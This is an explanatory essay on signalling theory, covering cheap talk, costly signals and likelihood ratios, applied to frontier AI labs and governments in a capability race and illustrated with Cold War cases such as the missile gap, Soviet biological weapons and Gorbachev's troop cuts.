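# How to read what AI developers and states say during a capability race

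## How words and costly acts carry information

In a capability race, each side speeds up AI development for fear that the other will get ahead. The competitors include frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, and the governments that host, fund or regulate these labs. They promise to test their models, warn about rivals, boast of progress and threaten retaliation. Anyone who has to act on these statements, such as a minister, an investor or a rival, must do so without knowing everything the speaker knows about itself, and the speaker may gain by misleading them.

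Economists and political scientists study this difficulty under the name of signalling. They use the term "the sender's type" for what the sender knows and the observer does not, such as the sender's true intentions or progress. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and that nobody can check at the time. A costly signal is informative because it costs an insincere sender more than a sincere one. The common summary of the theory, "ignore the words and watch the money", is bad advice because some cheap talk deserves belief and an observer can learn almost nothing from some expensive gestures.

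### Information as a ratio

A signal's strength as evidence depends on how many times more likely a sincere sender is to send it than an insincere one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, an observer multiplies their starting odds that the sender is sincere by this ratio.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab sincerely means to put safety before speed, which is odds of 3 to 7. The lab then signs a pledge that 90% of sincere labs and 70% of insincere ones would sign. Multiplying the odds by 90/70 gives 27 to 49, so the probability rises to about 36%. Now suppose the lab instead takes a harder step, such as giving outside inspectors lasting access to its staff and systems, and that 60% of sincere labs would do this but only 6% of insincere ones. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives 30 to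 7, so the probability rises to about 81%. The percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely sincere labs are to take the step than insincere ones. Admitting inspectors is therefore far better evidence than signing the pledge, even though fewer sincere labs would do it.

When all types send the same message, they pool, and the observer learns nothing because the likelihood ratio is 1. They separate when different types send different messages, and most real signals fall somewhere between pooling and separating.

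Silence is also evidence. In the example, 10% of sincere labs and 30% of insincere ones refuse the pledge, so a refusal is three times as likely from an insincere lab and lowers the estimated probability of sincerity from 30% to 12.5%. That is a drop of more than seventeen points, whereas signing raised the estimate by only six. When nearly everyone signs a pledge, refusing is typically stronger evidence than signing. But the absence of a costly signal is not clear proof of weakness. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a crisis in which a strong actor hides its strength while it bargains. A lab may also keep quiet about its precautions for security reasons.

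In practice, the percentages are hard to find. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that ethical declarations signal a developer's ethical intent only if the developers who make them also reliably behave better. The observer therefore needs a record of how developers who made such declarations later behaved. That record can become outdated. Rosenstock asks how far a signal keeps its meaning once senders know that it brings rewards. For example, a pledge that only careful labs wrote in one year may be standard public relations two years later.

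### When free talk deserves belief

A claim is easiest to believe when lying would hurt the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If a high-ability Sally would be bored in the easy job and a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. But if the demanding job pays enough that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. The claim is equally easy to make in both cases, but in the second Sally wants to be believed whether or not it is true.

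Talk has no direct effect on anybody's payoff, as Farrell and Rabin point out, but it can still matter because listeners act on it, and their actions affect payoffs.

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Typing a round number is free, but it still separates impatient sellers from patient ones, because only sellers in a hurry will accept the lower offers.

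Free talk can also fail when Sally has no motive to lie. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone), the employer ignores whatever she says, so she may as well say anything. Game theorists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd between people who share a language, since listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. But a public that has heard too many empty assurances from AI companies could come close to ignoring whatever they say, and a lab with something true to report could then not convey it through words alone.

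### Why vague talk survives

Most speakers in a race have interests that only partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication in this situation, and its standard example fits a lab and a regulator quite well.

Suppose the lab knows its new model's safety, ω, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The regulator cannot see ω, but it hears a message from the lab and then chooses how much freedom, a, to allow. The regulator wants a to equal ω and loses (a − ω)² when it misses. The lab wants a to equal ω + b, which is slightly more freedom than the model's safety warrants, and it loses (a − ω − b)² when it misses. Both sides know b, the lab's bias.

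Exact reports cannot stay credible here, because the lab would respond to any discount by exaggerating more. Suppose b = 0.05 and the lab's true value is 0.40. The lab would report 0.45 if the regulator believed reported figures, and 0.50 if the regulator learned to subtract 0.05.

Rough categories can survive. Suppose the lab can only say "low", "medium" or "high", and the regulator answers each word with the midpoint of the range it stands for. For the words to hold their meaning, a lab exactly on the border between two ranges must not care which word it uses. Its ideal must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Writing that condition out shows that each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting formula for the length of the lowest of N ranges:

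(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The length of the first range must be positive. With b = 0.05 and three ranges, the lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four ranges, the formula gives a negative length for the first, so there can be at most three distinct messages.

The lab at 0.40 would like 0.45. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, and saying "high" gets it 0.73. It truthfully says "medium" because "high" would overshoot 0.45 by more than "medium" falls short. The three words reduce the regulator's average squared error by roughly four fifths, from about 0.083 to about 0.016.

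As the bias b grows, the lab's statements can distinguish fewer ranges. They can distinguish two only if b is below 0.25, and at 0.25 or above they convey no information.

The ranges are also unequal, with "low" covering 13% of the scale and "high" covering more than half. A statement against the speaker's bias is therefore more precise than one in its favour. In this model, a regulator learns much less from hearing that a system is safe than from hearing that it is unsafe.

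Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory's most informative equilibrium permits. They ran the game with four language models released in 2024 and 2025, over 12,000 messages, and found that the models conveyed 1.8 to 4.2 times as much information as that maximum. The models gave nearly exact figures rather than vague ones, and exaggerated them upward by a steady amount that a receiver can subtract. A corporate communications department is probably closer to the theory's ruthless sender than a student volunteer is, but none of these experiments tested one.

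Listeners can learn more by hearing more speakers and asking about more things. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites the economist Marco Battaglini's result that full revelation is possible when multiple senders speak about a matter with multiple dimensions, but never when the matter has only one dimension. Two labs with different biases will tend to be reliable about different things. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proved that a long conversation can also achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal.

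### Two labs that would both rather slow down

Much of the talk in a race is about plans rather than facts, and a speaker can change a plan after announcing it. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to announced plans. A plan is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once others believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when the speaker intends to carry it out.

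In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a plan passes one test and fails the other. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. Here the players are two labs, and each chooses to slow down or to race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
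| **Lab A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both labs like mutual slowing best, and neither would abandon it on its own, since a lab that races while the other slows gets 8 instead of 9. Mutual racing is also stable, since a lab that slows alone gets 0 instead of 7. If Lab A puts the chance that Lab B will slow at p, then slowing is worth 9p to Lab A and racing is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Slowing is therefore the better choice only if Lab A is very confident that Lab B will slow too, with p above 7/8, or 87.5%.

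Lab B could try to supply that confidence by announcing that it will slow. The announcement is self-committing, meaning that if A believes it and slows, B does best by slowing too. But it is not self-signalling, because B would want A to believe it even if B had already decided to race, when B gets 8 if A slows and 7 if A races. Aumann concluded that an agreement to slow gives neither side any information about what the other will do. Farrell and Rabin accepted that this argument had force but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the players cooperate.

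Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with students in Barcelona. Each round paired two anonymous players, one of whom could first send a written note about what he or she intended to play. In a version that used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, the sender announced the cooperative choice in 89 of 90 pairings, and both players then made that choice in 77 of those 89. Without notes, both players made it 17% of the time. These results seem to clearly support Farrell and Rabin.

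In another treatment, with slightly different payoffs, the sender had to commit to a choice on paper before writing the note, and the receiver knew this. Both players cooperated in only 38% of pairings, compared with 88% with these same payoffs when the note came first.

Charness's counts also let us calculate the notes' likelihood ratio, which is how much more often senders who cooperated announced cooperation than senders who did not. When senders wrote the note before choosing, over three sets of payoffs, they announced cooperation in 296 of the 300 cases where they then cooperated and in 19 of the 30 where they did not, a ratio of about 1.6. When they chose first, the figures were 84 of 85 and 63 of 95, a ratio of about 1.5. By this measure, the notes were almost equally poor evidence in both treatments. But 91% of senders cooperated when they wrote first, compared with 47% when they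 chose first. The notes seem to have worked mainly by giving undecided senders a reason to cooperate, and hardly at all by exposing senders who had decided not to.

An earlier experiment supported Aumann's view. In Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), students in Manchester announced their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer. The payoffs again required 87.5% confidence that the other player would cooperate. Talk raised the rate at which both players cooperated from 5.5% to 18.5%. In a nearly identical game, a player who meant to defect had no stake in what the other did, and so had no motive to mislead. There, talk raised the rate from 2% to 70%.

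Charness later ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with one-way written notes and got 84% cooperation, so the payoffs alone do not explain the gap. Differences in the number of people speaking, the medium, or the students might explain it. Rival AI labs look more like the less encouraging versions of both experiments, because several labs speak at once and a lab that has already ordered the chips for its next training run has largely chosen its action before its message.

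All of this assumes that a lab would rather slow together with its rival than race alone. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 8 to 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does. In a game of this kind that Charness ran as a control, senders promised cooperation 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2% of pairings. Of the 9 senders who cooperated, 7 had promised to, as had 64 of the 81 who did not cooperate, so the likelihood ratio was almost exactly 1. Much of the disagreement about whether labs can end a race by talking is about which of these two games they are in.

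### Costs that separate

When words fail because both types would say them, a sender can try doing something that the other type would not do. Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973 with a model of the job market, in which education reveals able workers because it is harder for the less able, even if it teaches them nothing useful. The condition is short. Let V be what a sender gains if the observer believes it to be sincere. An act separates the types when

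cost to a sincere sender < V < cost to an insincere sender.

A costly act separates sincere labs from insincere ones only if the sincere labs will do it and the insincere ones won't. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either kind of lab. An act that costs a sincere lab 4 and an insincere lab 15 will separate them. If the act costs each of them 4, both will do it, and if it costs each of them 15, neither will. An act that costs both the same can separate them only if the sincere one gains more from being believed. For example, a state that really cares about a territory will spend more to be believed than a state that does not.

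A signal can also become less informative when different senders can produce it with similar ease. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies Spence's logic to job applications and start-up pitches. A polished application used to show something about its writer because an expert could produce one more easily than a novice. Generative AI makes it easy for both.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), the classic treatment in international politics, describes two ways for a leader to make a threat or commitment believable. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public statement that would be damaging to go back on. This damage is called an audience cost, and voters, customers, staff or allies impose it on a sender who backs down in public. Leaders can also sink costs by spending resources at the outset that they can't recover. Mobilising troops is the usual example, although it does more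 than cost money.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up having to fight. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon leaves as a puzzle. For an observer of AI companies, this matters more than the model's no-bluffing result, because it means a public vow is evidence but not proof.

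*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Fearon's two types are sunk costs, which the sender bears now whatever it does later, and tied hands, which cost the sender later and only if it backs down. Quek adds installment costs, which continue after the signal whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Quek also adds reducible costs, which the sender bears at the start and can recover by following through. One example of a reducible cost is evacuating civilians from a border, an expense that is wasted if no war comes but offset if one does.

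The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in 2023. The table shows CSET's examples beside the results of an experiment by Quek. He asked 1,707 American adults to judge a threat by one imaginary country against another. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and the answers produced a credibility score from 0 to 6.

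| Type of cost | When the sender pays | If the sender keeps its word | CSET's examples in AI | Credibility at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | It gets nothing back | Test facilities; licensing rules for algorithms | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, often repeatedly | It pays all the same | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
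| Reducible | At the start | It earns the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, a small cost did not increase credibility. Scores were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the difference was not statistically significant. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both the low and high levels. A high installment cost did not differ significantly from no cost, perhaps because people discount costs that the sender has yet to pay.

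These scores measure what readers found believable, not what insincere senders avoid. At a cost of zero, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Because wording alone shifted the scores by more than a point, comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which are gone whether or not the sender backs down. Many of the examples also combine more than one kind of cost. Building a test facility is a sunk cost, for instance, while staffing it each year is an installment cost. CSET adds two warnings that matter especially for companies: not every signal is intentional, and commercial firms may think about costs differently from governments. A fine or an embarrassing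 headline that would stop a ministry may matter little to a company that expects to win a large market.

### Talk before two audiences

Investors, regulators, staff and rivals usually all read a lab's announcements, and they do not all want to hear the same thing. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make cheap talk either more or less credible.

A lab may want investors to think its new model is powerful and regulators to think it is not. Suppose that convincing investors is worth 5 to a lab that has a powerful model and 2 to a lab that does not and will soon disappoint them, and that either lab loses 3 through extra rules if regulators are convinced. In private, both labs would claim power to investors and deny it to regulators, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, the lab with the powerful model gains 5 and loses 3 by claiming power,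 so it makes the claim. The other lab would gain 2 and lose 3, so it does not. Each audience's presence keeps the lab honest with the other, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons called mutual discipline.

Adding an audience can also make a lab less truthful. A lab may be willing to tell a regulator the truth in a closed meeting but have strong reason to distort it when investors are listening. It is therefore worth noticing when a lab tells different audiences different things, and when it repeats a claim to an audience likely to punish it for making that claim.

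Economists separate cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as a setting where senders can withhold information but cannot lie. In that setting, observers should pay attention to what is withheld. If a lab could show a good test result without any disadvantage to itself and does not, the likely reason is that the result is bad. *Lobbying with two audiences* adds certified statements to the model of Farrell and Gibbons. Mutual discipline then disappears, and a new case becomes possible in which the sender reveals everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. An inspector who meets with a lab in private may therefore learn things that no published report would contain.

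### Four questions to ask of any signal

An observer assessing a real promise, warning or threat will seldom have payoffs to put in a table, but can learn much of what the table would show by asking four questions.

1. **Would a sender with the opposite plan do the same?** If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the observer should believe roughly what he or she believed before. The best evidence is the record of senders who did the same thing earlier and then went back on it.

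2. **What does it cost, and whom does it cost more?** A large sum is not enough if an insincere sender would spend it just as readily. It also helps to ask when the sender pays, and whether it can get the money back by breaking its word rather than by keeping it.

3. **Who can check it, and when?** An audience can punish a broken promise only if it finds out. A promise that an outsider can check next month ties the sender's hands. One that only the sender can check, or that outsiders can check only after the dangerous step has happened, is not far from cheap talk.

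4. **Does the sender gain from being believed whatever it plans?** This is Aumann's objection, and it catches many appeals for joint restraint. It does less damage when the sender has not yet made up its mind, so the observer should also find out what the sender had already built, bought or signed before it spoke.

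## Soviet missile boasts, treaty promises and troop cuts

Observers seldom learn whether a government meant what it said. The Soviet Union is an exception, because spies, satellites and archives later revealed much of what its leaders knew when they spoke. Over three decades, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and Western governments took the boasts too seriously. Soviet leaders also signed a treaty that they went on to break. They announced troop cuts, which Western governments did not take seriously enough, and then carried them out.

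### Missiles that existed mostly in speeches

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik, the first satellite, followed on 4 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went further on 5 February 1959, declaring that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* shows that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in June 1959. A year later the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

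The Soviet Union had four missiles and wanted Washington to believe it had hundreds. It would also have boasted if it had hundreds, so Washington could not learn from the boast how many it had. The test flights were informative, because a state without a working missile cannot fire one across Siberia. But they showed only that the missile worked, since a country with four missiles could have run the same tests as a country with four hundred. Khrushchev combined an empty claim about quantity with a true one about technology, which made the empty claim easier to believe.

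Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. The table tracks US estimates of the ICBM force the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. The figures come from Bird and Bird, the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected by mid-1961 |
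|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers; Air Force at least 120; Army and Navy "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers; Air Force about 50 |
| Later count | 4 launchers |

The highest estimate came more than a year before the mass-production speech, and the estimates fell while Khrushchev went on boasting, so his boasts alone can't explain the estimates. The CIA's review lists them among several influences, along with Sputnik, earlier Soviet progress on shorter-range missiles and fear for American bomber bases. The boasts mattered because analysts had little other evidence. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal".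 He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

In late 1960 Khrushchev privately told officials from allied communist countries that 300 missiles would be enough to "destroy" the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) used this as evidence that Soviet leaders had worked out how many ICBMs they needed. A footnote reported that senior Soviet missile officers had called the suggestion of hundreds of missiles "idle talk" for the present. The officers had no obvious reason to play down their programme, so their remark was probably better evidence than anything Khrushchev said. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers much the same that spring.

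In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts noted that the Soviet Union had made 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected, and concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and the United States had seen no sign of them. Most estimators replied that they could not treat the lack of evidence as proof that the missiles did not exist.

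The strength of each side's argument depended on how much of the Soviet Union the United States had photographed. Suppose a large force meant ten missile complexes scattered at random over the likely territory. Photographs covering a twentieth of that territory would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If they covered half, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Finding no complexes was weak evidence against a large force in 1959, but would have been strong evidence two years later.

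The estimate changed because of CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 the United States had good coverage of more than half of the likely missile deployment areas. Many suspected sites had no missile complexes, and the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers.

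Khrushchev gained little from the bluff. His six-month ultimatum over Berlin collapsed in 1959 when NATO held together, even though American analysts believed in his missiles. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. A boast may therefore backfire if it frightens a richer rival into an arms race. By 1961, and probably by 1959, the United States was ahead in missiles. John F. Kennedy nevertheless used the supposed Soviet lead against the Eisenhower administration while the CIA's projections were falling, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) is an early study of the deception and of the gap between what Soviet leaders threatened and what they could do.

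### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. For over twenty years it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

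After signing the treaty, the Soviet government enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian biotechnology business. The programme kept a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

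In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people. When the United States suggested in 1980 that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. TASS called the charge a plan for "spurring up the arms race", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

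The American charge was correct, but some allies and independent experts doubted it. They thought the evidence was thin, and Washington had other reasons to make such a charge during a bad year in relations with Moscow. The United States also linked it to a claim, which many scientists later rejected, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. To outsiders, both governments seemed likely to have made the same statements whether the charge was true or false.

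Better evidence came from people with inside knowledge. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported his admission as a vindication of the American analysts. Russian and American researchers then spent two years interviewing survivors and studying health records. They traced the outbreak to the military facility, according to the Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

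Signing the convention did not show whether a state meant to comply, because a state that meant to cheat had as much reason to sign as an honest one, and perhaps more. The Soviet signature helped to keep rivals out of the field and did not open any Soviet laboratory to inspection. In an invented example, a cheating state gains 5 from looking compliant and loses 20 if others expose it. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is only 1, so the state signs. If inspectors raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss is 10, which exceeds the gain, and the state does better to stay out or stop cheating. Only then does a signature start to distinguish honest states from cheats. Inspectors would have made the Soviet signature informative even before they found anything, because a cheating state would have had to fear exposure.

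### How large a concession must be

Unlike Khrushchev, a government that really wants to end an arms race must convince a rival of something true, but an aggressor would say the same thing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models this problem with trustworthy states, which, like the labs in the stag hunt, would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, and untrustworthy states, which would rather exploit it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

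A simplified version shows why the size of the concession matters. Let s be its size, and let p be the sender's estimate of the chance that the other side will respond in kind. A response is worth G to a trustworthy sender and H to an untrustworthy one. Each unit of concession costs the trustworthy sender a, and costs the untrustworthy one b. A sender makes the concession only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, so the concession separates the two types when

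pH / b < s < pG / a.

In this example, p is 50%, G is 12 and H is 8. Each unit conceded is a loss of 1 to the trustworthy state and 2 to the untrustworthy state, because an aggressor gives up tanks it planned to use. The untrustworthy state will therefore concede up to 2 units, and the trustworthy state up to 6. Both would concede 1 unit, so the rival learns nothing from a concession of that size. A concession of 4 is informative because only the trustworthy state would make it.

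The range depends on the circumstances. If the tanks are obsolete and giving up each one loses either type only half a unit, the untrustworthy state will concede anything up to 8, so a concession of 4 no longer helps tell the two types apart. Even a trustworthy state will concede no more than 2.4 if it thinks the other side has only a 20% chance of responding. A rival known to dismiss every gesture will therefore see only small ones, even from a sincere government.

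Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether trustworthy states can find such a concession in practice. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions, expect even states that mean no harm to compete. Their opponents think a rational and benign state should always be able to find a signal of the right size. Yoder and Haynes note that little empirical work addresses the question.

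### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, inviting the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and so was giving up very little, that the United States still needed to test its weapons, and that it could not adequately verify a ban.

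This was a reasonable reading in August 1985. A country that has just finished testing loses little by pausing and can start again when it likes, so an untrustworthy government might have done the same. But the pause lasted more than eighteen months while the Americans kept testing, and it held back the Soviet weapons programme more with every month. In 1986 Moscow also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The moratorium was much better evidence of good faith when it ended in February 1987 than when it began.

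In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also accepted the kind of inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused as spying. American inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed, visit declared bases at short notice and keep a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors had matching rights in the United States. Accepting such inspections is riskier for a government that cheats, which could be caught, than for an honest one, which gives up some secrecy. The biological convention created no such difference between honest and cheating governments.

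Gorbachev announced the largest unilateral step in a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He promised to cut the Soviet armed forces, then about five million people, by 500,000 within two years. He would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Including the western Soviet Union, the promised cuts came to 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

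US intelligence had not predicted the cut. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) includes an estimate from two weeks before the speech, in which analysts judged that Moscow preferred to trade cuts with NATO. They allowed for small unilateral gestures "for political effect" and warned that the Soviets might pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. On the day of the speech, Doug MacEachin, the head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that talk of very large cuts was "plausible but totally unfounded". A news bulletin about the 500,000-troop cut arrived before the hearing ended.

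Sceptics then gave reasons to discount the speech, some of them good. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard for Moscow to keep so large an army, and asked whether the soldiers cut would come from combat units or construction brigades. In Kydd's terms, this is the case of the obsolete tanks, where a cut looks large but barely weakens an aggressor. The promise was also reversible. According to a US intelligence memorandum published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviets were "free to adjust the process as they proceed". Even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's.

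The make-up of the cuts partly resolved this. According to the Los Angeles Times analysis *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* (January 1989), the six tank divisions that Gorbachev had promised to disband were more than 40% of those stationed in Eastern Europe, while the 50,000 troops were only about 10% of the total there. An army needs tank divisions for a surprise attack. A government that wanted to save money but keep the option of attacking would have done better to cut support troops, such as clerks and builders.

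The cuts also hurt Gorbachev politically at home, in ways the West could hardly see. He told the full Politburo about unilateral cuts only on 3 November, with the defence minister in the room, and never mentioned the numbers. The withdrawals angered many officers, and Savranskaya and Blanton connect that anger with the attempted coup against him in August 1991. Such damage, however severe, cannot persuade observers who do not know about it.

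Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, had a different objection. He feared that an early summit would create a euphoria that Moscow could use to "undermine Western resolve", and he called the United Nations speech largely rhetorical. According to the introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, others in the administration suspected a scheme to separate West Germany and other allies from the United States. This kind of objection is hard to answer with any concession, because a bigger concession would lull the West more effectively. Anyone who reasons this way should say in advance what would change their mind.

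By April 1990 the reductions had seriously weakened the Soviet military, according to the introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990). Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Bush's slow start delayed arms reductions, including a treaty to halve strategic weapons that he signed only in 1991, by at least a year. They base this on Soviet documents that Bush had not seen. Soviet willingness to sign also does not prove that the two sides would have settled the remaining details sooner.

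Gorbachev's government was not sincere about everything, either. At the same Politburo meeting, he warned that if the country published its true military spending, "our new foreign policy will go to hell". Ten months after the United Nations speech, Pasechnik defected from a biological weapons programme that was still running. The government was therefore misleading others about anthrax in the same year that it was trustworthy about tanks. An observer should be careful about extending trust from one subject to another, particularly from one that inspectors can check to one that they cannot.

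### What readers bring to a signal

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. He used "signal" more narrowly than later writers, for statements and acts whose meaning rests on a shared understanding. Khrushchev's speeches were signals in this sense, and a liar can use such signals as easily as an honest sender. An index, such as a launch pad in a satellite photograph, carries evidence of its own because observers believe it is tied to what the sender can do or wants to do.

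A sender who knows which indices a rival is watching can try to fake them. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and by 1956 American officials estimated that Moscow could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

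CIA economists found a better index in the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in runs such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19. So the factory was building the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and producing about half as many. The Soviets had probably never thought of the tail numbers as a message, which made them harder to fake.

Readers' own interests can distort how they interpret even a good index. In August 1960 the Air Force, whose budget depended on a large Soviet threat, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected 200, and the CIA's director chose 400. There turned out to be 91 launchers. The Army and Navy came closest, but they competed with the Air Force for money and so had a reason to prefer a low figure, which makes their success only modest evidence that they reasoned better. In 1988 the allies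 also had a stake in their reading. Senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that a public less afraid of Moscow would be less willing to pay for defence, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2018) released.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) argues that the cost of a signal depends on the reader as well as the signal, because people accept information that fits their wider beliefs and find reasons to dismiss information that does not. Standard models treat cost as a property of the signal alone. In survey experiments, members of the American public judged reassuring gestures by other countries. Those who had needed the least reassurance to begin with changed their minds most, so the gestures drove opinions further apart, whereas standard theory predicts agreement.

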